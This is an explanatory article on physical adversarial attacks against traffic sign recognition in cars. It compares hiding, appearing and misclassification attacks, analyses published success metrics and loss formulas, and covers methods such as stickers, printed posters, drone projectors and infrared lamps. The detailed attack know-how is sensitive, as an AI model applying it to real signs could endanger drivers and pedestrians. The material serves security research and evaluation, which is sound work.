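# Misclassification attacks on traffic sign recognition, and how their effects compare with hiding attacks

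## How a car reads traffic signs and how its reading can be disturbed

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds road signs in a car's camera images and reports their meaning to the driver or the driving software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen fit a windshield camera for it. Since at least 2017, security researchers have looked for ways to make TSR fail by altering the sign rather than the car. A misclassification attack makes the system read a real sign as a different one, for example a 35 mph limit as 85 mph. A hiding attack makes the system miss the sign. Both act on the same chain of processing, which runs from a camera image to an icon on the dashboard or a change in the car's speed.

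### From the camera to a recognized sign

The camera usually sits near the interior mirror and films the road ahead, as Menon (2026) describes in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. It produces a stream of still images called frames. A frame from a city street may contain a stop sign, two parking signs, shop lettering and the back of a truck, and the one sign that matters may fill only a tiny part of the image.

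The term "sign recognition" covers the work of two kinds of neural network. An image classifier takes a picture already cropped to the sign and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 40". It always returns some class, so it cannot miss a sign. An object detector takes the whole frame and must find the sign before labelling it. Cars need a detector because their camera images are not already cropped to the sign. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* that most of the early physical attacks targeted classifiers. Success against a classifier on a few still pictures is weak evidence that an attack would work against a detector on live video.

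A one-stage detector, such as YOLO, locates and labels objects in a single pass, which makes it fast. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each region. Researchers usually consider two-stage detectors more accurate, but one-stage detectors sometimes score higher. Jia and colleagues compared the two designs on mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects, and measured 77.8% for YOLO v5 and 72.6% for Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues, using different training data, measured 83.1% and 87.1% respectively. Carmakers do not disclose their models, so outsiders generally do not know which design a given car uses.

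Both teams worked with YOLO v5, and its output is a good illustration of what a detector computes. The model lays three grids over a frame of 640 by 640 pixels, with 20, 40 and 80 cells to a side, and makes three predictions per cell. That comes to 25,200 candidate boxes for every frame. Each candidate consists of:

- four numbers that fix the position and size of a rectangle, the bounding box;
- an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object at all;
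- one class score for each class the detector has learned, which is its confidence that the object belongs to that class.

The detector that Jia and colleagues trained covered 50 classes of sign, so each box carried 55 numbers. Almost all the boxes are useless because they cover sky, road or half a sign. The software multiplies each box's objectness score by its highest class score and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold, which was 0.25 in these experiments. If several of the remaining boxes overlap on the same sign, it keeps the one with the highest score.

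For example, suppose a detector draws a box around a 40 km/h sign and gives it an objectness score of 0.9, a class score of 0.8 for "limit 40" and a class score of 0.1 for "limit 60" (the numbers are invented). Multiplying the objectness score by the highest class score gives 0.72, well over the threshold, so the detector reports a 40 sign. If something lowers the objectness score to 0.2, the product falls to 0.16 and the detector reports nothing, even though "limit 40" still has the highest class score. Lowering every class score would have the same result. If the objectness score stays at 0.9 but the two class scores are swapped, the detector reports a 60 sign with the same confidence of 0.72.

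The car repeats this process for every frame. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 meters a second, so if its camera can pick out a sign from 40 meters away, the approach lasts just under three seconds, or about 85 frames at 30 frames a second. The frames vary in quality, so some will produce no reading and a few may produce the wrong number. In footage that Jia and colleagues shot with phone cameras, detection of even the unaltered sign dropped sharply at about 25 meters.

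A usable product therefore has to combine results over time. One common technique, object tracking, links detections from frame to frame and typically bridges gaps of up to three seconds. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested also kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. An error in one frame therefore does not necessarily cause the car to make an error. The share of frames in which an attack works measures model-level success. System-level success depends on whether the car shows or acts on the wrong result when the sign must be obeyed.

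### Which signs a car reports, and when

No car in these studies recognized every kind of sign. Wang and colleagues tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. One recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits, and one recognized both. The 2021 car that Jia and colleagues drove recognized only speed limits. Altering a stop sign has no effect on a system that doesn't recognize stop signs, even if the alteration fools a model in the laboratory.

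The timing also depends on the sign. In all three cars that handled speed limits, the new limit appeared on the display only when the body of the car was halfway past the sign, however early the camera had detected it. The car that Jia and colleagues used also waited until it had passed the sign. The delay makes sense because a limit applies from the sign onward, and showing a higher limit early could lead the driver to speed up too soon. The system has to show a stop sign on the approach, because the driver needs to stop before passing it. In the one car that handled both kinds of sign, the stop icon came on before the car reached the sign and stayed on until the car had passed it.

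### What the result feeds in 2026

In the simplest case, the car displays the sign as an icon in the instrument cluster, on the central screen or in a head-up display, and leaves the driver to act on it. In the European Union, the sign reading also feeds intelligent speed assistance, a compulsory system that compares the car's speed with the limit. The system has been required in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024 (European Commission, *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*). A second phase of the same law added other equipment requirements in July 2026 (The Next Web, *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*, 2026). The Commission has committed to evaluating the law in 2027, according to the European Transport Safety Council's response to a Commission road safety review (ETSC (2026)).

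The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. As adopted in 2021, it lets a manufacturer use cameras, map data or both to determine the speed limit. The preamble adds that a physical sign showing a numerical speed limit should always take precedence over any other information in the car. The system must determine the limit on such a sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it, provided the sign was in unobstructed view for at least one second beforehand.

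When the driver exceeds the speed limit, the car gives one of four kinds of feedback, chosen by the manufacturer. Two start with a flashing visual signal and add a sound or a vibration if the driver keeps speeding. The addition comes after three seconds at 30% or more above the limit, or after six seconds at speeds slightly above it. In the third, the accelerator pedal pushes back against the driver's foot. The fourth slows the car automatically. The driver can override any of these by pressing harder on the pedal and can switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start.

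These rules tolerate a fair amount of error. To be approved, a system must have the correct limit for 90% of the distance of a test drive, and for at least 80% on each type of road. The requirement covers only signs that are not significantly damaged and have nothing covering them. The European Commission foresaw "vandalised" and "manipulated" signs, and said that the driver always remains responsible. Cars on sale can do considerably worse than 90%. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports a study by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research center, in which one model, the MG ZS, displayed the wrong limit one time in four. This is only one model, but it made these errors without being attacked, so a single wrong number on a dashboard is poor evidence of an attack.

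Other functions act on the reading more directly. Tesla's owner's manuals, which are undated and cover features that vary by market, describe one called *Speed Assist*. While cruise control is on, the driver can touch the speed limit icon to set the cruising speed to the detected limit, plus or minus any offset the driver has chosen. If the system is uncertain about a limit, it may show no icon, in which case it also gives no warnings.

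Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a beta feature, goes further by stopping the car at detected stop signs when cruise control or the Autosteer lane-keeping function is engaged. The car slows down, marks the planned stopping point with a red line on the display, and stops there. If no red line appears, the car does not brake. The feature relies mainly on the cameras and uses maps to improve accuracy. Tesla warns that it may detect a stop sign wrongly and slow the car unnecessarily.

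Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* automates driving under a driver's supervision. According to its manual, the car's speed depends on posted limits, navigation data, the speed of surrounding traffic, records from other Teslas and a profile that the driver selects. The driver can also set the percentage by which the car may exceed the "currently detected speed limit" to keep up with traffic. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Tesla offers such an offset in Europe too. A misread limit is therefore only one of several influences on the car's speed in this mode, whereas a dashboard icon shows only the misread limit.

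### How an altered sign disturbs the reading

Dirt, glare and bent metal can make a car misread a sign, but an attacker can also cause a misreading deliberately with an adversarial example. This is an input that someone has changed so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The change is usually one that a person would ignore or hardly notice. The idea dates from 2014 and began with image classifiers. If a model f assigns the correct label y to an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) is no longer y.

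A few irregular colored blotches on the 40 km/h sign can make the detector report 60. They raise its class score for "limit 60" above its score for "limit 40", while a driver sees a dirty or vandalized sign and still reads 40. Random blotches of the same size would probably not have this effect. The attacker chooses the blotches' shape and color by calculating how they will change the model's scores.

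A researcher working on a computer can edit an image's pixels directly, but an attacker at the roadside has no access to the image inside the car and can only change what the camera films, most often by putting stickers on the sign or covering it with a printed poster. Printing alters the colors, and the camera then photographs the result from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Many patterns that fool a model on a computer stop working under these conditions, so Jia and colleagues treat physical attacks as a separate and harder problem.

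How the attacker calculates the pattern depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and learned parameters, and can work out exactly how changing any pixel would shift any score. Production cars allow only black-box access, meaning the attacker has neither the structure nor the parameters, and Wang and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer these cars.

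An attacker who does not know a system's internals usually uses a transfer attack. The attacker computes the pattern with white-box access to a freely available model, called the surrogate, and then applies the pattern to the target system. The attacker hopes that two models trained for the same task share some weaknesses.

A pattern computed on one detector sometimes fools others. Jia and colleagues used YOLO v5 to compute a pattern meant to turn a 40 sign into a 60 sign, then tested it on four other detectors trained on the same collection of signs. Faster R-CNN read the altered sign as 60 in 59% of the frames in which it had read the unaltered sign correctly. The corresponding figures were 46% for SSD, 2% for RetinaNet and 0% for CenterNet. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, a separate pattern succeeded in nearly all frames on the first two detectors and in about half on the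 others. Making an unknown model give one particular wrong answer is evidently harder than making it give any wrong answer. The researchers suggest that part of the shortfall came from the weaker detectors' trouble with small, distant signs.

Attacks have transferred even less reliably to real cars. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published hiding attacks, computed each on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove their four cars toward the resulting signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign type, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer success of 51.6% between academic models. But the other two combinations, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, worked in all three runs, a higher success rate than those attacks had between academic models.

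Three runs at 5 mph is a small sample, and a failed run on a closed system is hard to interpret because the researchers could see only the display. A correct icon might mean that the pattern had no effect on the car's detector, or that it fooled the detector in most frames but the few remaining frames were enough for the system to register the sign.

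## What separates a misread sign from a hidden or an invented one

A detector can give a real sign the wrong class, miss a real sign, or report a sign where none stands. Jia and colleagues built attacks that cause each of these errors. Their hiding attack makes the detector miss a 40 km/h sign, and their appearing attack makes it report a 5 km/h limit where there is only a meaningless printed pattern. They built two misclassification attacks. The untargeted one succeeds if the detector gives the 40 km/h sign any wrong class, while the targeted one succeeds only if the detector reports a class chosen in advance, here 60 km/h.

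### Success in a single frame

Jia and colleagues count successes by comparing the detector's output for the clean sign, x, with its output for the altered sign, x′. The detector computes its confidence as Z = P × max(V), where P is the objectness score and V is the list of class scores, and checks Z against a threshold of 0.25. With y as the correct class and y′ as the attacker's chosen class, the conditions for success are as follows.

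| Attack | Condition for success in a frame | Frames in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Z(x) is above 0.25 and Z(x′) is below it | All frames |
| Appearing | The highest class score for x′ is that of y′ | All frames |
| Untargeted misclassification | The highest class score is that of y for the clean sign, but not for the altered sign | Frames in which the detector reads the clean sign as y |
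| Targeted misclassification | The highest class score is that of y for the clean sign and that of y′ for the altered sign | Frames in which the detector reads the clean sign as y |

In the earlier example of a 40 km/h sign, a low objectness score hid the sign, and swapped class scores turned it into a 60. An attack on the class scores can also hide the sign. Suppose a sticker meant to change the class leaves objectness at 0.9 and lowers "limit 40" to 0.15, but raises "limit 60" only to 0.2, and no other class scores higher. The confidence is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is too low for the detector to report the sign, even though objectness is still high.

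This sticker also meets the formulas for two different attacks. The confidence is below 0.25, which meets the condition for hiding. But "limit 60" has the highest class score, which meets the condition for targeted misclassification because that condition has no threshold. Jia and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their text describes a targeted success as a detection in the target class. They describe an untargeted success more loosely, as an altered sign that is "not detected as the original category", which is also true of a sign that the detector misses altogether. Strictly, a misclassification attack has worked only if the detector still reports the sign but gets its class wrong.

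### Why the success rates do not compare

The denominators matter as much as the conditions. Suppose a camera films 100 frames of an approach, and the detector finds the clean sign in 80 of them and reads it correctly in 75. A hiding attack that worked in all 80 would score 80%, because the 20 frames in which the detector missed the clean sign still count in the denominator. A misclassification attack that worked in all 75 would score 100%, because only those 75 frames count. The scores differ even though neither attack could have done better. The gap is widest at long range, where the detector often misses even a clean sign.

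Jia and colleagues tested their four attacks on YOLO v5 from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. The hiding attack succeeded in 96% of frames, the targeted misclassification attack in 93%, the untargeted one in 90% and the appearing attack in 60%. The denominator used here puts hiding at a disadvantage, so its small lead over misclassification is, if anything, understated. Oddly, the targeted attack did better than the untargeted one, even though any frame the detector reads as 60 is also one it does not read as 40. The explanation must be that the two attacks used different patterns in different footage, and I would not read much into a difference of a few points.

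A fair test of an altered sign needs a clean sign in the same frame for comparison. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed stop signs altered to make Faster R-CNN report a person, a sports ball, or anything other than a stop sign. They stood each print beside a real stop sign in a parking lot and drove slowly toward the pair. The detector found the real sign in every frame, so every frame was a fair test of the altered one.

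| Goal of the pattern | Frames | Wrong class | Nothing detected | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Any error | 367 | 6 (as a bird) | 361 | 0 |

All three patterns kept the detector from recognizing the stop sign in almost every frame, mostly by making it report nothing. The untargeted pattern hid the sign in 98% of frames and changed its class in 2%. Chen and colleagues count both outcomes as untargeted success, which is reasonable if the question is whether the car will notice the stop sign. A reader who takes "untargeted success" to mean a misread sign will misunderstand the result.

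The confidence threshold also affects whether a frame counts as a misread sign or a hidden one. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 instead of the software's default of 0.5. Indoors, they photographed the "person" print from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the detector reported a person in 13, or 87%. In four of those 13, its confidence was between 0.41 and 0.49. At the default threshold it would have reported nothing in those four, so the targeted success rate would have been 60%. The share of photographs without a reported stop sign would have stayed at 93%.

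When a detector labels a stop sign as a sports ball, it has misclassified the sign. But a TSR system passes on only signs, so for the driver the stop sign is missing. Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical system would need to detect sports balls at all. A false "person" is different, because driving software does react to pedestrians. These odd labels come from the training data. Chen and colleagues' detector was trained on the 80 classes of COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs in which the stop sign is the only traffic sign, so it could not misread a stop sign as a speed limit. Jia and colleagues trained their detector only on traffic signs, so it could only mistake one sign for another.

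### Projected signs, copied signs and altered digits

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a car's camera system display a wrong speed limit without touching a sign. They mounted a portable projector on a drone and tested a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera with a small display that warns the driver but does not control the car. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the drone projected a picture of a speed limit sign, the display showed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30. A later account of the experiment, *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues), says the picture fell on a building near the passing car.

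This was an appearing attack, because the camera detected a sign where none stood. The driver could not have told that from the display, which went from 30 to 90 just as it would have if the camera had misread a real 30 sign.

The team had first studied the camera on the ground, by driving toward a projection screen at about 25 km/h. The camera could recognize a sign projected for a tenth of a second. It recognized signs in the wrong colors, even in black and white, but none of the seven wrong shapes the team tried, including a triangle, a star and an arrow. It also missed signs less than 16 cm across.

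Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that the company reserves the word "spoofing" for inputs that a human would not recognize as an attack. In its view, the system had done nothing wrong by accepting an image of a street sign. The reporter replied that no human driver would have taken the projection for a real sign.

Some researchers draw the line close to where Mobileye does. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a pattern as an appearing attack only if it looks inconspicuous and people do not see the target sign in it. An ordinary stop sign fails this test because people see a stop sign, just as the detector does. The researchers showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the given type. For a normal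 sign, 90% said yes, compared with 21% for the researchers' own disguised pattern. An older computer-generated image containing the word "STOP" got 68%, so the researchers disqualified it.

A plain picture of a 90 sign would presumably fail the test too, but it still makes the system report a sign where no such sign stands, which is what matters to the driver. The projection and the disguised pattern do exploit different weaknesses. The system identifies the projected picture correctly but cannot distinguish light on a wall from a metal sign, whereas it misidentifies what the disguised pattern shows.

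Unlike an invented sign, a real sign has a correct answer that the detector can get wrong when light is projected onto it. *SLAP* (2020) describes indoor experiments with an office projector two meters from a real stop sign, and reports how often the detectors still find a stop sign. A low count means that the attack worked, but it does not separate frames with a wrong class from frames with no detection.

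An attacker can also replace the whole face of a sign with a printed copy, though it is then unclear whether the original sign is still there to be misread. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) compares full-size posters with stickers on a stop sign. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. In the laboratory, the rates were nearly equal at about 85%. Chen and colleagues also used whole prints, and Jia and colleagues had theirs made to the specifications of real signs.

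I treat all of these as altered signs because a person still reads the original message. To keep that message readable, Chen and colleagues let their pattern change only the red part of the sign and left the white letters intact. Covering a 40 sign with an ordinary 60 sign would be dangerous, but a detector that read 60 would not be making a mistake, because people would read 60 too.

The same test is inconclusive when people might also misread the sign. The security company McAfee found that a small alteration to a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Tesla models read 85. A Mobileye spokesperson responded that the altered sign would also fool a human into reading 85, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). The article describes the change as one that a passing driver would almost never notice. The two statements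 are compatible, since a driver who overlooks the alteration might read the sign as either 35 or 85.

If most drivers would read 85, the camera read the sign as people do, and the attack is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial example. If most would read 35, it is a clear misclassification. A study like that of Ma and colleagues could test this by showing drivers the sign for as long as they would see it from a moving car. The result would still be a percentage, since even the normal sign in their study did not convince everyone, and one person in ten doubted it.

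### From the frame to the dashboard

Everything so far concerns what a model does with an image, and most research doesn't look beyond that. *SoK* (2022), a survey of 63 works on attacks and defenses for the AI in autonomous driving, found that 90.5% measured effects on a single component, such as the object detector. Only 25.4% measured effects on how the whole vehicle drives, and some works did both.

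An attack that fools the detection model may not affect the car. Ma and colleagues tested an older pattern that made YOLO v3 report a nonexistent stop sign in 98.6% of computer-composed images. It never made the car stop in ten simulated drives, because it worked only from about 15 meters away, too late to influence the car's decision. The pattern that Ma and colleagues designed worked from 30 meters and stopped the simulated car every time.

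Wang and colleagues judge an attack on a production car by what the car displays when the driver needs the sign. The attack fails if the car shows the correct sign and succeeds otherwise. This rule is sensible for the hiding attacks they tested, but it would not distinguish a misread sign from a hidden one, because a car that showed 85 instead of 25 would count the same as a car that showed nothing.

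What the driver sees also depends on which signs the car reports. Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that the detector reads it as a 45 mph limit in every frame. The four cars that Wang and colleagues tested differ in the signs they recognize, and the same misreading could have three different results (assuming that their detectors make this error at all):

- In the car that recognizes only stop signs, no icon appears. The stop sign is missing.
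- In the two cars that recognize only speed limits, the driver would never have seen a stop icon anyway. Now a 45 mph limit appears that no sign on the road sets, which amounts to an invented sign.
- In the car that recognizes both, the stop icon is missing and a false limit appears.

Misreading a speed limit sign can also have the same effect as hiding it. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports simulations of an infrared display that interferes with recognition of a German 30 km/h sign. Depending on the model, common wrong answers included limits of 50, 70 and 80, and "No Vehicles". These models were classifiers, so they had to give some answer. A car that displays only speed limits would show the wrong limit after a reading of 50, but no limit after a reading of "No Vehicles".

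Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion saw both outcomes when they projected 21 values that do not occur on real speed limit signs for a Mobileye camera to read. The camera ignored 15 of them, including 27, 43 and 150. It read one value, 5, correctly and misread the other five as limits it knew: 69 became 60, 71 became 70, 88 became 80, and both 180 and 190 became 110. The same device can therefore respond to a strange sign with a wrong number or no number, and it is hard to predict which.

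Jia and colleagues' test of a 2021 car may be a real case of a misclassification attack that ended as a missing sign. They drove the car past one 40 sign with the hiding pattern and another with the untargeted misclassification pattern, and they report that it did not display 40 for either. They mention no other limit in its place. If the display did stay blank, the misclassification pattern could have caused this in several ways, which would all look the same on the display. The car's detector may have taken the sign for something other than a speed limit, which this car does not report. It may have read a different wrong limit from frame to frame, so that the software discarded them all. Or the pattern may have weakened the correct class without raising any other class far enough, so that the confidence fell below the car's threshold.

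## How a sign is altered so that a model assigns it another class

To make a detector report a 40 km/h sign as a 60, an attacker has to lower the score for "limit 40", raise the score for "limit 60" and keep objectness high. A pattern that only lowers the score for the correct class may leave the sign unread instead of misread. The change must also be small enough for drivers to ignore and still work after printing and filming. Researchers combine these goals into a single number, the loss, which falls as the pattern comes closer to meeting them. A computer then adjusts the pattern in small steps until the loss stops falling.

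### The general formula

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, give the usual formula for a targeted attack on a digital image. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y′ the class that the attacker wants, the computer looks for the x′ that minimizes

d(x′, x) + λ × ℓ(x′, y′)

Here d measures how much the altered image x′ differs from the original, and ℓ is low when the model is confident that x′ belongs to class y′. Raising the weight λ makes the attack more reliable but the change more visible.

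Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attack works similarly, but the software adjusts the image and leaves the parameters fixed. With white-box access, it can calculate which way to adjust each pixel.

Sitawarin and colleagues define ℓ as the highest score of any other class minus the score of y′. If a classifier's raw scores are 9 for "limit 40", 4 for the target "limit 60" and lower for every other class, this gap is 5. Lowering the 9 or raising the 4 narrows the gap, and the answer changes to 60 once it falls below zero. The researchers let the gap fall further, to a chosen negative value, so that the target class wins by a margin and one poor frame does not change the answer back to 40.

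Studies differ most in how they limit the visible change. Sitawarin and colleagues use a mask to confine the pattern to the surface of the sign. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, add a loss term that rises when the red, green and blue values of the pattern differ. This keeps the pattern white, gray or black, like dirt or graffiti. Very faint patterns disappear in printing and filming, so Sitawarin and colleagues also set a minimum size for the change, below which further shrinking no longer lowers the loss.

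### Keeping the sign detectable

The formula above is enough to fool a classifier. A detector can also discard the sign, so Jia and colleagues include objectness in their formulas. In the table, P is the objectness score, V(y) is the score of the true class and V(y′) is the score of the target class. The computer minimizes the terms.

| Attack | Terms in the loss | Effect on objectness | Effect on class scores |
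|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 1/(1 − P) | Pushes it down | None directly |
| Untargeted misclassification | 1/P + 1/(1 − V(y)) | Holds it up | Lowers the true class |
| Targeted misclassification | 1/P + 1/V(y′) + the sum of 1/(1 − V(z)) over every class z except the target | Holds it up | Raises the target and lowers the rest |

Each loss also includes the squared difference between the original and altered images, and a weight that sets how much visible change the attacker accepts.

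A fraction such as 1/P keeps objectness up because it grows steeply as P approaches zero. For the 40 sign from the earlier example, with objectness at 0.9 and "limit 40" at 0.8, the untargeted terms add up to 1/0.9 + 1/0.2, or about 6.1. A pattern that lowers "limit 40" to 0.1 and leaves objectness alone reduces the total to 2.2. A pattern that lowers both scores to 0.1 increases it to 11.1, which is worse than having no pattern. In the hiding loss, the same fall in objectness reduces the total from 10 to 1.1.

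No term in the untargeted loss raises the score of a wrong class, so the loss can be low even when every class score is too low for the detector to report the sign. A pattern designed to change the class would then hide the sign instead, which may be what happened in the researchers' production car.

The targeted loss avoids this by raising the score of one chosen class, but the paper appears to misprint it. The printed sum runs over every class except the true one, y, so the target's score would appear in both 1/V(y′) and 1/(1 − V(y′)). Together these terms are smallest at a score of 0.5, so minimizing the loss would not raise the target's score further. Nothing would lower the true class's score either, since YOLO v5 scores each class separately. A "limit 40" sign that scored 0.5 for the target, "limit 60", and still scored 0.8 for "limit 40" would be classified as "limit 40". The paper's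 text describes an attack that removes the features of the original class and adds those of the target, which only makes sense if the sum leaves out the target, as in the table.

The attacks also differ in how many of the detector's candidate boxes they act on. Several boxes usually cover the same sign, and a hiding attack fails if any of them stays above the threshold. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the hiding pattern on the ten most confident boxes that overlap the sign well. They compute the untargeted pattern on the three boxes that fit the sign best, and the targeted pattern on only one. A targeted attack can presumably fail as a result, since the detector may still classify a neighboring box as 40 with higher confidence.

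### Averaging over distances, angles and lighting

A pattern computed for one picture can depend on exact pixel values, which change as soon as the car moves. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker minimizes the average loss over many simulated views of the sign:

D(δ) + c × the average over t of ℓ(t(x + M × δ), y′)

In this formula, δ is the pattern, D(δ) its size, M the mask and c a weight. Each t is a random change to the picture, such as tilting, dimming or shrinking it. At every step, the computer draws a batch of these changes, applies them to the altered sign and adjusts the pattern to lower the average.

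Sitawarin and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging over views on 1,000 pictures from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign. They compared their method with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an established method that does not average over views. On unchanged digital images, the two had almost equal success rates, 99.1% and 96.4%. After random changes of perspective, brightness and resolution, 3.6% of the patterns computed with averaging stopped working, compared with 89.8% of the others.

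The simulated views have to resemble what a car's camera films. Jia and colleagues added blur to imitate camera shake and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. They also pasted the sign into many street scenes so that the pattern would not depend on one background. The calculation often failed to converge when the sign was small, so they made the sign between a tenth and a half of the picture's width in 80% of the simulated views and smaller in the other 20%.

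A pattern can have a low average loss and still fail in some views. For example, one that works from 10 to 20 meters and fails beyond that may have a lower average loss than one that works moderately well everywhere. These formulas also ignore the order of the views, although a real car films the sign from far to near.

### Early attacks on classifiers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. To compute the sticker pattern, they combined photographs of the sign from different distances and angles with simulated changes. The classifier labelled the sign as 45 mph in all the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

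Sitawarin and colleagues needed only one picture of a sign to design an altered version. *Rogue Signs* is a short companion to their longer paper, *DARTS*. They printed altered signs as 30-inch posters, fixed them to a pole and drove toward them at about 10 mph from 80 feet away. Software searched the video for circles, cropped them out and passed them to a classifier that had scored 98.5% on ordinary signs. The classifier returned the attacker's chosen class in 95.7% of the frames in which the software had found the sign. Morgulis and colleagues later tried the *DARTS* approach on a production car.

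This is a strong result, but it comes from a small test. The researchers tested two altered signs and analyzed every fifth frame of a drive lasting about five and a half seconds, which gives about 33 frames per run. They also did not test the pattern against a learned detector, because the software found the sign by its round outline, which the attack did not change. Frames in which the software detected no sign did not count against the attack.

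The choice of classifier matters at least as much. Eykholt and colleagues built a small network, now called LISA-CNN after the collection of American signs it was trained on. Later studies kept using it, along with a larger network called GTSRB-CNN. Pavlitska and colleagues compared these two and a third common baseline with five general-purpose image classifiers. They inconspicuously altered a picture of a stop sign so that networks trained on the American signs would classify it as a 45 sign. The three baselines did so with about 80% to 95% confidence. Three of the general-purpose networks also did so, but with only 31% to 47% confidence, and the other two resisted the attack.

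The researchers also printed altered stop signs for the three baselines, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera toward them. LISA-CNN trained on the American signs returned the chosen class in every frame. When it was trained on the German signs, the success rate was 1.7% for an inconspicuous pattern and 39.1% for a conspicuous one. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the size of the datasets explains the difference. The American dataset, in the version they used, has 6,834 images in 16 classes, and the German one has 51,839 images in 43 classes.

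The comparison is also limited, because it included no printed signs for the general-purpose networks, and some of the networks trained on German signs misread even unaltered pictures. Even so, a 100% success rate on LISA-CNN is weak evidence about any other model, and several newer studies still rely on the same two baselines.

### Infrared light and edge patches

Stickers on a sign are visible to anyone. Many camera sensors also register near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so an attacker can use it to change the camera's picture of a sign without changing how the sign looks to drivers. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) project a pattern of small squares onto the sign with an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film. The equipment costs less than $50. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter,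 and the researchers report that carmakers often omit the filter because it costs money and weakens the camera's vision in the dark.

Zimmer and colleagues use a program that moves some of the squares at random, gets the classifier's scores and keeps the new arrangement only if the loss has fallen. Because the program does not calculate which way to change each pixel, it needs no knowledge of the model's parameters. It does need the scores, which a car's display does not show, but the researchers suggest that an attacker might get them through a debug interface.

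They tested three targeted scenarios. In "brake", the goal was to have every speed limit classified as the lowest one. In "acceleration", it was to have every limit classified as the highest, and in "ignore stop", to have a stop sign classified as a speed limit. From a car moving at 30 km/h, the classifiers gave the chosen class in 98.0% of the frames for "brake", 90.0% for "acceleration" and 84.5% for "ignore stop".

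Sunlight is the main obstacle to the attack. In simulations with German signs, the success rate for "brake" fell from 96% in near darkness to 41% at 4,000 lux, and full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux. The road tests took place at about 1,000 lux, with the lamp two meters from the sign. The researchers tested the targeted attacks only on classifiers that received cropped pictures of the sign, and they tested only hiding against detectors.

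The infrared display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* is a spinning bar of LEDs, which the camera records as a glowing disc or a pair of sectors. The camera's exposure has to last at least one rotation, which restricts the attack to dusk and night. The attack is untargeted, so when the researchers simulate many positions to choose where to put the display, they count any misreading as a success.

In their physical tests, this gave little control over the new class. They filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from four distances, using two classifiers and two light patterns, for 32 combinations in total. "No Vehicles" was the most common wrong class in 21 of these, and a speed limit was the most common in only three. These results only partly matched the simulations. With a full disc of light, "No Vehicles" was the most common simulated result in three of the four pairings of sign and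 classifier. The exception was the stop sign with the classifier ResNet-50, where the most common result was "Road Work" in the simulation but "No Vehicles" at every distance in the physical test. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to how the camera recorded the stop sign's red.

"No Vehicles" may have been so common for the 30 sign because the German "No Vehicles" sign is an empty white disc with a red rim, which is roughly what remains of a 30 sign when glare washes out the number.

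The success rates also varied with distance. With the full disc in front of the 30 sign, ResNet-50 misread 3% of frames at 5 meters, 77% at 10 meters, 100% at 15 meters and 56% at 20 meters. With the stop sign, it misread every frame at all four distances.

A third way to conceal a patch is to place it along the sign's edge. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the pattern in a narrow ring that follows the sign's outline, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring covers less than 10% of the picture on average. They optimize the patch to lower the true class's score, averaged over four random views, without targeting a particular wrong class. They also add loss terms to match the patch to the color and texture of its surroundings.

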